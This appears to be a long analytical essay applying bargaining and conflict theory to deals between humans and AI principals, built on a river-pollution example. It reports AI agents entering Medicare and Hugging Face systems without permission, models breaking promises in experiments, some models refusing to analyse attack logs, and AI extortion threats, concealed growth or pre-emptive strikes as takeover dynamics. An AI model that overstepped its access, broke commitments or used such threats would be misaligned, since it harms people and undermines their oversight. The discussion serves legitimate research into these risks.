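Harold Demsetz thought competition would solve the problem, because rival extortionists would drive the price of extortion down to zero. His argument seems wrong for a river, because the town needs every polluter to hold back.

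Medema finds another defence more convincing, that the theorem assumes fully specified rights, which rule out extortion. An AI with no right to go to level 3 can't charge the town for staying below it. But this defence also shows how much the remedy depends on enforcement. If nobody can stop the AI from ignoring the town's right, the disagreement point is whatever the AI chooses to do.

*A magnificent business prospect* (Medema, 2014) shows that in the debates of the 1960s and 1970s, whether scholars thought the Coase theorem still held when people could use extortion depended on the assumptions they read into it. Coase thought strategic behaviour was unimportant and expected people to agree on a reasonable division of the gains. Jack Hirshleifer contrasted the Coase theorem, in which people never miss a chance to cooperate for mutual gain, with what he called "Machiavelli's Theorem", in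 which they never miss a chance to exploit each other. He considered both partly true.

Lower transaction costs don't necessarily favour cooperation. Medema notes that free communication may make agreement less likely, because threats also become free to send. The same would be true of the AI delegates that Krier hopes will make bargaining almost costless, since they could make threats as quickly as offers.

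### Threats that a majority can't copy

Threats are also a problem for Christiano's argument that humans with 99% of the world's resources could keep 99% of the influence by copying whatever the AI does. In his example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority has no way to copy this. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is, but can imagine it being a big deal.

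Nash's formula also gives an even split. Suppose the world is worth 100 and each side's payoff is its share. If destruction leaves both sides with 0, the AI gets ½ × (100 + 0 − 0) = 50. This moves 49 from humans, who started with 99, to the AI, which started with 1. Humans could also threaten to destroy the world, but the disagreement point would be the same, so the split would still be even.

Splitting the humans into 99 coalitions doesn't help either. If 100 unrelated actors each owned 1% and each could destroy the world, an even split would leave everyone with the 1% they began with. But the human coalitions share many values. Each would lose most of what it cares about if the other 98 were destroyed, while the AI would lose only its own 1%, so the AI's threat is much easier to believe.

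Christiano's second case is human fragility. People need their bodies and the ecosystems that feed them, so an AI that only wanted to make paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck those ecosystems. Giving people an aligned AI doesn't remove this weakness, because the AI may need them to stay alive long enough to work out what they want and tell it. Anyone who can threaten the people can therefore put pressure on their AI too.

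He thinks that in an extreme case some people could go into storage and be revived later. Most people would hate a world where this was necessary, and he considers it very unlikely. He also points out that the AIs could be the vulnerable ones, because machines need complex infrastructure. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might well depend on power stations and chip factories that humans control. This would give humans a counter-threat like the town's electricity supply, as long as the AI had no supply of its own.

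Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues more generally that unaligned AIs could start wars and pandemics, cause food shortages or even remove the oxygen from the air, while humans with aligned AIs could do much less harm to those AIs. In Nash's formula, such actions reduce the humans' disagreement payoff a lot and the AI's only a little, and this difference makes a threat valuable.

Byrnes and Christiano see much the same problems with the strategy-stealing assumption. Byrnes concludes that it is more or less false and not worth people's time. Christiano agrees that it isn't really true, but thinks it is close enough to be a good starting point for looking at what can go wrong. On threats specifically, Byrnes has the better argument, because a threat exploits a difference between the two sides, and copying the other side's strategy only works where they are alike.

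Christiano's third case is an actor that doesn't care whether the world survives. It can use risky but productive technologies that more careful actors avoid. It can also make commitments that strengthen its negotiating position but might lead to the loss of part of the universe. He isn't very worried about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Few people want to kill everyone, but he thinks enough do to make deliberate extinction the larger danger. He adds that this could change with technology.

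His argument is mainly about accidents, so it is less reassuring about commitments. Even if a reckless AI never wanted to destroy anything, it might still gain from being the kind of actor that would destroy things.

### Stopping the minority

Christiano's answer to many of these problems is that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, so it doesn't have to copy the minority. For example, a town that shuts the valve on the waste tanks doesn't need to work out how to respond to a threat of level 3.

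How well this works depends on what the threat requires. If destroying the world took a large factory and ten years of work, humans with 99% of the resources could probably find the factory and close it. If it took one small laboratory, they might not find it in time. To prevent that, they would need to watch every laboratory, including those owned by AI principals whose property rights are otherwise secure.

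Humans would also have to act before the AI could carry out the threat, because any later attempt to stop it might provoke the harm. But an AI that expected humans to take its property whenever they felt threatened would have a strong reason to prepare a threat in secret. Clear limits with predictable inspections would give it less reason to do so than a general power to seize its property.

A majority can also make a threat less harmful, as the town did with its emergency water supply. Stocks of food and vaccines would improve humans' disagreement payoff against many different threats and would also help in natural disasters.

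### Refusing to pay

If humans can't prevent a threat, they can still adopt a policy of never paying. An AI that would threaten level 3 only for the money has no reason to make the threat if it knows the town won't pay.

The policy can work even if the AI isn't certain the town will stick to it. Suppose the AI has bound itself to carry out the threat if the town refuses to pay. If the town pays, the AI gets 155, which is 40 more than the 115 it would get by bargaining from level 2. If the town refuses, the AI gets 60, which is 55 less than 115. The AI will therefore make the threat only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 55/95, or about 58%.

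This protection is weakest against an actor with little to lose. The AI with 1% of the world gains 49 if humans give in and loses 1 if they refuse, so the threat is worth making whenever the chance that they give in is above 2%. Humans would have to convince it that they were almost certain to refuse.

It is hard to be that convincing, because refusing can leave the town much worse off once the AI has made the threat. If the town refuses and the AI carries out the threat, the town gets −200, compared with −105 if it pays. If the AI is bluffing, the town can refuse, bargain from level 2 as before and end up with −65. For a single threat, refusing is better on average only if the chance that the AI will carry it out is below about 30%. The town may still want to refuse when the chance is higher, because paying once would show other AIs that threats work.

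This gives each victim a reason to pay and leave others to deal with the consequences, like a household that lets its neighbours pay for clean water. A national law against paying, a kind of inalienability rule, would help. But it would be harsh on the first town threatened, so the rest of the country might have to promise to help that town recover.

Commitments on both sides can end in disaster. If the AI has bound itself to go to level 3 and the town has bound itself not to pay, the plant goes to level 3 and the total is −140. Each side wants to commit first and make sure the other knows it, so both have a reason to act before thinking carefully.

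A refusal policy also requires the town to recognise a threat. Suppose the AI says that its tanks are full and it needs the space, so level 3 is now worth 110 to it. If this is true, the AI would go to level 3 even if nobody could pay it, and the harm is an ordinary by-product. The AI would accept 40 to return to level 1, and the town would gain from any payment under 180, so a town that refused on principle would lose a joint gain of 140. But the town cannot tell from the AI's statement whether it faces a threat, because the AI would say the same thing if it were lying.

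If researchers ever learn how to verify what an AI wants, an AI that could prove its aims would have a good reason to do so here. Otherwise, the town could check how much the plant discharged before anyone offered it money. If the plant had never gone above level 2, the town could offer to pay only for cuts from level 2. An AI that expected this rule might discharge at level 3 from its first day so that it could bargain from a higher baseline. It would then be spending solely to establish a claim, which Coase assumed would not happen. To prevent this, the town would need to have an enforced discharge limit in place before the plant opens.

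## Making promises binding

Even if the town refuses to pay in response to threats, it must still decide when to pay the AI for a promise. Suppose the AI holds the right to discharge and no court will enforce a contract. At the start of each month, the town pays the AI 45, and the AI promises to stay at level 1. The AI ends the month with 70 + 45 = 115 if it keeps the promise, and 100 + 45 = 145 if it discharges at level 2 anyway.

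Cheating gains the AI 30 once, but if the town notices and never pays again, the AI earns 100 instead of 115 in every later month. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when the prospect of losing future gains is enough to keep both sides to it.

The AI's discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 received next month, and it determines whether gaining 30 now outweighs losing 15 in every later month. The later losses total 15 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 15δ/(1 − δ) in today's value. The AI keeps its promise if this total is at least 30, which is true when δ is at least 2/3.

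An AI with long-term goals would probably be far more patient than this. But the discount factor also reflects the chance that the deal ends for some other reason. If there is a 40% chance each month that the plant will close for good, even a perfectly patient AI has a discount factor of only 0.6, and it will cheat.

The threshold also depends on the terms of the deal and on how well the town can detect cheating.

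| The deal | Discount factor the AI needs to keep its promise |
| --- | --- |
| The town pays 45 and notices cheating by the end of the month | 0.67 |
| The town pays 45 and notices a month later | 0.82 |
| The town pays 45 and has a 10% chance each month of noticing | 0.95 |
| The town pays 31 and notices by the end of the month | 0.97 |

If detection takes an extra month, the AI gains 30 twice before the payments stop, and δ² must be at least 2/3. If the town instead notices cheating with probability q each month, δ must be at least 2/(2 + q). A very patient AI that expected the deal to last might therefore stay honest even if the town rarely tested the water.

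The price matters because an AI paid barely more than its minimum of 30 loses little by breaking its promise. At a price of p, the threshold is 30/p. A town that haggles the AI down to 31 saves 14 a month but gets a much less reliable promise.

If the town paid at the end of the month, the temptation to cheat would shift from the AI to the town. The town could save 45 once by not paying but would lose 15 in every later month, so it would keep its promise only if its discount factor were at least 3/4. Daily payment helps both sides, because the AI then gains only 1 by cheating before the next payment is due.

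A reputation with other towns helps less if the AI can cheat them all at once. Suppose the AI has the same deal on ten rivers, and all ten towns stop paying if it cheats one of them. It would gain 30 by cheating one town and then lose 150 a month, so a discount factor of 1/6 would be enough to keep it honest. But it could cheat all ten in the same month and gain 300 for the same monthly loss, which raises the threshold back to 2/3.

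### End dates and second chances

Now suppose both sides know that the plant will close after a year. In the twelfth month the AI has no later payments to lose, so it will cheat, and the town won't pay. But then the AI has nothing to lose by cheating in the eleventh month either. The same reasoning applies to the tenth month and every month before it, so the town never pays. Game theorists use the term "backward induction" for reasoning from the last move to the first.

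An uncertain end date undermines promises much less than a known one. If the plant had a 10% chance of closing each month, a perfectly patient AI would have a discount factor of 0.9 and would keep its promise. The two sides should therefore avoid fixing a final date, but they can't always do so, because somebody may already have announced when a newer system will replace the AI.

The town will also be tempted to forgive the AI, because punishing it hurts the town too. When the town stops paying, it saves 45 a month but suffers another 60 of harm, so it loses 15 a month. If the AI expects the town to resume the deal after one month, it gains 30 by cheating and loses only 15. To deter cheating, the town would have to withhold payment for at least three months, and even then the AI would need a discount factor of at least about 0.81. The promise is credible only if the AI believes the town won't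 renegotiate too soon.

### When one side has to invest first

Small monthly payments can't protect a large investment that one side has to make at the start. Suppose the town supplies the plant's electricity and could spend 8 on a power line designed for the plant. The supply is worth 10 to the AI over the old line and 22 over the new one, so building the line creates a gain of 4. Nobody else has any use for the new line. Once the town has built it, the AI can offer 1 for the supply, and the town will accept because it would otherwise get nothing. If the town foresees this, it won't build the line.

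Economists call this the hold-up problem. One remedy is an option that would let the AI buy the supply at a fixed price of 15. The AI will use it only if the supply is worth more than 15, so the town builds the line and makes 15 − 8 = 7. But if the AI can let the option lapse and then make its own offer, it will offer 1 again, and in theory the option gives the town no protection.

People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011, sellers faced this choice with the same numbers, in euros. Sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% of pairs with an option that the buyer could renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract gave both sides a sense of what they were entitled to.

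In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller decided whether to adapt a piece of equipment for one buyer, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own side's profit. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios and ran each under five kinds of contract with three pairings of models, for a total of 1,440 games.

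| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs that invested | AI pairs that invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The buyer offers a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the prompt mentions 15 as a common price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
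| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The models did what backward induction predicts. One seller explained that the buyer would decline the option and offer about 0 whether or not the seller adapted the equipment, so adapting would cost the seller 8 and gain it nothing. The sellers were right to expect low offers. When the researchers told buyers that the seller had already adapted the equipment, no buyer offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000.

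To test whether the instruction to maximise profit caused this behaviour, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half of them without the instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to state the revenue they expected. Sellers still invested every time under the closed option, and never without a contract or under the renegotiable option. This is good evidence that the instruction wasn't responsible, although some of the prompts still described the payoffs as profit.

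The models might also have remembered the textbook answer that an option protects an investment. To check, the researchers changed the numbers so that investing no longer made sense. In one case, the option price was 10 and the equipment was worth 14 to the buyer even if the seller didn't adapt it. The buyer would buy it anyway, so adapting it would only add to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted the equipment.

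In another test, the buyer made the investment, and either the buyer or the seller named the price. Both models invested only when they could name the price themselves, and chose the best amount in all 768 decisions. This suggests that letting the town name the price could be another remedy in the power line case. But the side that names the price also has to choose it well. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, gave up an average of 88.9 out of a possible 137, mostly by offering the seller far more than necessary.

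In all of these games, the two sides met only once. If the same pair had traded every month, the buyer might have paid a fair price to keep the seller investing. The prompts also listed every payoff, which no real contract does, and the results for models and people come from separate experiments. Still, models that reason backwards this reliably would probably apply the same reasoning to a deal with a known end date, so a human town can't count on an AI delegate to keep a bargain out of habit or fairness.

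The closed option has a weakness that the experiment could not show. If the buyer lets the option lapse, the adapted equipment is still worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so both would gain from a new deal. The rules of the game prevented that deal, but on the river someone would have to prevent it.

### How often language models break promises

Promises have some effect on people even when nobody enforces them. Yao and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which promises and threats both reduced hold-up, and a sense of fairness made promises easier to believe than threats.

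*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises between language models in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, and each move onto a coloured square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Only players who reach the goal score, earning 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The players often need each other's chips, and they can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves.

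Six models played on 80 boards, each model against a copy of itself. On average, they failed to keep 32% of their promises to hand over chips. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Not every failure was deliberate, because some of these players had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. Another language model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, and both players had to approve it. The game made the payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. With these contracts, the players' average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

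Contracts helped the weaker player most. On boards where only one player needed help to reach the goal, that player scored 68% higher with a contract. The other player's score didn't change significantly, although a stronger bargainer might have demanded something in return for helping. When the players negotiated over points instead of squares, the contracts on these boards were often very unequal.

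On boards where both players needed help, contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. Both players reached the goal 46% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. They promised each other about as many squares as in the automatic contracts, but the promised squares didn't cover everything they needed. They then made fewer extra trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

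These models are all small or old by late 2026 standards, and most played each board only once per contract type. A frontier model might keep more promises, or break them more selectively. The large differences between models are probably the more lasting result, and they mean a town can't infer how one AI will behave from its experience with another.

### Finding out who broke the promise

A town can punish cheating only if it discovers it and knows who is responsible. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents give some idea of how long it takes to discover a violation and identify who is responsible, though none involved a broken contract and the agents were working for the companies that developed them.

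In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
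| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

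OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and about 29 more to tell the agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and accepted that it should have given notice much sooner.

A delay of 83 days would not by itself ruin the river bargain. If the town took three months to notice cheating, the AI would need a monthly discount factor of about 0.87. The greater danger is that the town would never notice it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

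The victim can also detect the harm quickly without knowing who caused it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day without realising its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while asking Hugging Face for help with what had looked like a separate investigation.

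Hugging Face also had trouble studying the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A town that relied on an AI delegate to investigate the plant could have the same problem, so it should test the delegate on this task beforehand.

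By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected this to take months. Few victims could afford such a search, and they wouldn't have the data.

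In all these cases, the victims depended on the company behind the agents to tell them what had happened. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded to the Australian inquiry that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary, and said they would welcome a duty to report.

Victims have received little redress so far. OpenAI apologised to Australia, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, though its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

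The Australian government has promised stronger rules. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and plans a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One recommendation is to consider a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government expects to introduce its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

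These reforms rely on a company that keeps records and has something to lose. If an AI principal ran the plant and cheated, it would have the best records of what it had done but no reason to search them and tell the town. The town would need its own tests at the water intake and, if several plants shared the river, a way to tell their discharges apart. Otherwise it might stop paying an honest AI because another had cheated, which would give both AIs less reason to keep their promises.

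### Escrow and automatic payment

Escrow can make the promise binding without relying on future dealings. The town gives 45 to a third party, who pays it to the AI at the end of the month if the water tests show level 1 and returns it to the town if they don't. An AI that cheats and is caught ends the month with 100 instead of 115, so it has no reason to cheat, however impatient it is, even in the last month before the plant closes. The town can't cheat either, because it no longer controls the money.

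This works only if the tests are fairly reliable. If they catch cheating with probability q, the AI expects 145 − 45q from cheating, so q has to be at least 2/3. The AI could make up for weaker tests by adding a deposit of its own. With a 10% chance of detection, it would need to have 300 at stake to offset a gain of 30, so it would have to deposit 255 on top of the town's 45.

When evidence arrives late, the third party can hold the money longer. If a test took three months to produce a reliable result, each payment would arrive three months later, and the AI might ask for slightly more for the wait. Escrow is less useful for harms that take decades to appear, because few sellers would wait that long to be paid.

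Software can hold and release the money automatically, as in CT-Bench. This suits deals over things computers already control, such as computing time or network traffic. But a program can't measure what is in a river, so the town and the AI would still have to agree on a laboratory and trust its results. The AI gains 30 a month if the laboratory reports level 1 when the plant is at level 2, so it could offer a dishonest employee up to that much. Two laboratories that don't know each other's results would be harder to bribe.

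Automatic payment is also fast, which can be a disadvantage. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them as they trade. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading seems to have caused. They want safeguards in place beforehand. The river contract could, for example, limit how much money moves in a day and pause if a test result looks impossible.

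They also propose digital credentials that let agents show who they are. Without them, an AI that had cheated one town could escape its reputation by approaching the next under a new name. Wyse and colleagues point out that anyone can start or shut down an AI agent at will, so it may not have a stable reputation to protect. If an AI runs as several copies, the credential would have to belong to whoever controls them, or the AI could cheat through one copy and keep trading through another.

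Software might even solve the problem with the closed option. Suppose the AI deposits 20 and loses it if it takes electricity over the new line for less than 15. Offering the town 1 would then leave the AI with 22 − 1 − 20 = 1, while paying the agreed 15 would leave it with 22 − 15 = 7. The town must have no power to waive the penalty. Otherwise, the AI could refuse to buy anything until the town waived it.

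But a contract that nobody can change is dangerous when circumstances change. The governments on the Rhine kept their agreement going partly by revising it. Wyse and colleagues expect their automatic contracts to work less well where people can't foresee every outcome. A compromise would be to let the two sides revise the terms only if an outsider approved, after checking that neither was exploiting an investment the other had already made. The outsider would need good judgement, though, and automatic contracts were meant to remove that need.

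### Who checks, and who enforces

Outside checks are limited by the access the checkers receive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike, along with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains. That period excluded the Medicare breach, which had happened less than three weeks before it began.

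In the river example, the town and the AI should therefore agree before the first payment on what the inspector may see, and neither should be able to dismiss the inspector without the other's consent. It would be better to let the inspector visit at any time than only after a complaint, because the town may never know it has grounds to complain.

Escrow limits what the AI can gain, but it can't make the AI repair damage. If the AI goes to level 2, the town gets its 45 back and is no worse off than with no deal. If the AI pumps out its tanks and does 200 of harm, a refund of 45 covers little of the loss. To guard against that, the town would need a larger deposit or somebody who can close the plant. A deposit is also useless if the AI doesn't want what the third party is holding, or can take it.

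If the AI were a company's delegate, a court could enforce an order to close the plant through the company's directors and bank accounts. If the AI were a principal, the court would need control over something the AI depends on, such as its electricity or computers. Other AI principals might help by refusing to trade with one that broke its contracts, since they would also want contracts to be reliable. But they could just as easily keep trading with an AI that broke only its promises to humans.

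It might be simpler to make cheating physically impossible. The town could fit a lock to the plant's outflow that prevents discharges above level 1. But the AI would probably refuse if the town held the key, because the town could then stop paying and leave the lock in place. The AI would be stuck at level 1 with 70, when it could have had 100 without a deal. A third party would have to hold the key and open the lock if the payments stopped.

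The AI also needs to trust whoever enforces the deal. A human court would be deciding between humans and a party that can't currently sue, and a human legislature could change the rules or confiscate the deposit. If the AI expects this, it will ask to be paid in advance, and the town will again have to rely on the AI's patience. A panel chosen jointly by humans and AI principals might be more acceptable to both sides, but its rulings would matter only if someone stronger than the losing side was willing to enforce them.

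## Whether the settlement survives a shift in power

A court that can close the AI's plant today may not be able to close it in twenty years. The AI earns money from the river bargain and can spend it on more plants, more computers and better defences, until no human authority can enforce anything against it. If humans foresee this, they have a reason to break the bargain first, while they would still win.

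### Why two sides that want peace can still fight

War destroys things, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide the prize according to the odds and avoid the damage. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states may fight anyway for two main reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and can't bind itself now.

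Suppose humans and an AI principal share a power grid that yields 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on, and the fighting costs each side 0.1. Humans would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, because the AI is growing. Both sides know this.

Humans can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from attacking now. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole 1 this year. Next year the AI could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves humans at most 0.4. Peace therefore gives humans at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so they attack.

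| What happens | Humans | AI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack this year | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Peace without a binding promise, at best for humans | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Peace if the AI could bind itself to take 0.4 next year | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The fighting wastes 0.2, and both sides would do better if the AI could commit to taking only 0.4 next year. But by then the AI can get 0.6 by fighting, so it would break such a promise, and humans know this.

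*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general mechanism. To avoid a war, the weaker side must promise the temporarily stronger side at least as much as that side could secure by fighting. Once the weaker side has gained power, it may want to use its new strength to break the promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, it certainly will want to, so the stronger side fights while it still has the advantage.

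In the example, a slightly smaller shift in power would keep the peace. If humans still had a 0.4 chance of winning next year, they could keep 0.5 then, and peace would be worth as much to them as fighting. Higher costs of fighting would also keep the peace. Humans prefer peace if their own cost of fighting this year plus the AI's cost of fighting next year is more than 0.3, and here the total is only 0.2.

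In this case the humans attack, while the AI would rather wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models predict this pattern, because a rising state gains from peace while its power grows. They also point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. An AI that expected humans to attack would have a reason to hide its growth or strike first.

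The AI would also have a reason to grow more slowly. If it left humans with a 0.4 chance of winning a war next year, it would get 0.5 in peace instead of 0.3 in war. So an AI might gain from limiting its own power, provided that humans could verify the limit.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two other kinds of conflict. In one, attacking first brings a large advantage. If either side could win a prize of 1 with probability 0.8 by attacking first, at a cost of 0.1, each would expect 0.7 from attacking, and no division of the prize gives both sides 0.7. In the other, the two sides are bargaining over something that affects their future bargaining power. Humans who sold their chip factories to an AI would lose the income and much of their ability to refuse the next demand, so they might turn down a price that looked generous.

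Powell (2004) traces the coups and secessionist civil wars in other scholars' models to the same cause. AI could also shift power between groups of humans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

### Nobody can bind the ruler

No outsider can hold the two sides in the example to a deal. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu described a similar problem in ordinary politics. As Krier summarises it, nobody outside can enforce a contract with the sovereign, so people who hold power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. For example, a ruler who is paid to keep taxes low can raise them after receiving the money. Coase's reasoning therefore doesn't carry over to politics. If it did,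 citizens could pay a ruler to give up a harmful policy, and a country would end up with efficient laws whoever ruled it.

Either humans or AIs could lose property rights that the other side had promised to respect. A human legislature that lets AIs own property today can take the property back next year. If AIs later controlled the courts and the police, humans would depend on AIs to keep the same kind of promise.

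Krier calls this a tricky challenge and proposes two countermeasures. Bargaining between AI agents would create public prices and records, which would make it politically harder to take what somebody owns. Governments could also automate their own oversight, for example by using AI to audit spending, settle disputes and detect when special interests have captured a regulator.

Public records help when the ruler depends on the people who read them. A government that needs votes and taxes would hesitate to steal openly, and in the power grid example an outcry would deter an attack if it lowered the payoff from attacking by a little over 0.1. But an AI that no longer needed anybody's votes, taxes or work would have no reason to fear an outcry, and the records would give it an accurate list of what it could take.

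Audits have a different weakness, because an auditor can only report a breach and somebody else has to punish it. If AI systems ran the audits, the courts and the police, they would also hold the power that most needs restraining, though this could work well if they were loyal delegates. Krier's countermeasures therefore help against corrupt humans but offer little protection against an AI principal that has become the strongest party.

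### Trade as a reason not to attack

If neither side can promise to keep the peace, the next best thing is for both to lose by breaking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade could have this effect if AIs had the legal rights they need to trade. They begin with a game in which AIs have no rights, are roughly as capable as humans, and want different things from them. The law treats AIs as property, so a company can switch off or retrain an AI that uses the company's computers for the wrong goals, and the AI has a reason to resist. Each side can either attack, permanently disabling the other, or leave the other alone.

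| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't deter them, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

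A law against deleting or retraining AIs might help a little. If it left obedient AIs with 1,500 while the humans who exploited them kept 3,500, the AIs would prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them 1,000. But this depends on the exact numbers. If attacking an unprepared opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also lose from the law and gain nothing, so AIs would expect them to repeal it.

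Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the right to make contracts. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer does best to take the goods and not pay, so nobody trades and each side gets 1. If a court enforces the deal, each side gets 3 from trading. A successful attack yields 5,000, but only once, while trade can continue and brings each side more than 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

A contract between the two sides not to attack each other would be worthless, because the court that enforces it would not survive an attack. Small contracts work because a court can enforce each of them, and together they give both sides something to lose by attacking.

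Contracts need two other rights. Without property rights, anybody could take what an AI had earned, and if the AI could not sue for damage, humans could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for next to nothing. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to people it had imprisoned, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

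### What the result depends on

The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but if the players are too impatient, no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, that is about 0.80 per year, which a patient AI would easily meet. If a round lasts a month, the yearly factor must be above 0.993, and a 1% chance each year that trade ends for some other reason would be enough to make attacking the better choice. The payoffs are only illustrations, so the result depends on how much trade brings in compared with what a conqueror could seize. Trade also must not have a known last round, or it unravels by backward induction.

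Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side wants to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10,000 in total to an AI, and it thinks humans will attack with probability x. It expects 10,000 × (1 − x) from trading and 1,000x + 5,000 × (1 − x) from attacking, so it trades as long as x is below 83%. If trade is worth only 5,500, x has to be below 33%, so trade that is barely better than conquest gives weak protection when the two sides distrust each other.

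Critics are most likely to attack the assumption that AIs will want to buy human work. Salib and Goldstein base it on comparative advantage. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but her half-hour is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, because it would rather use its chips to look for primes.

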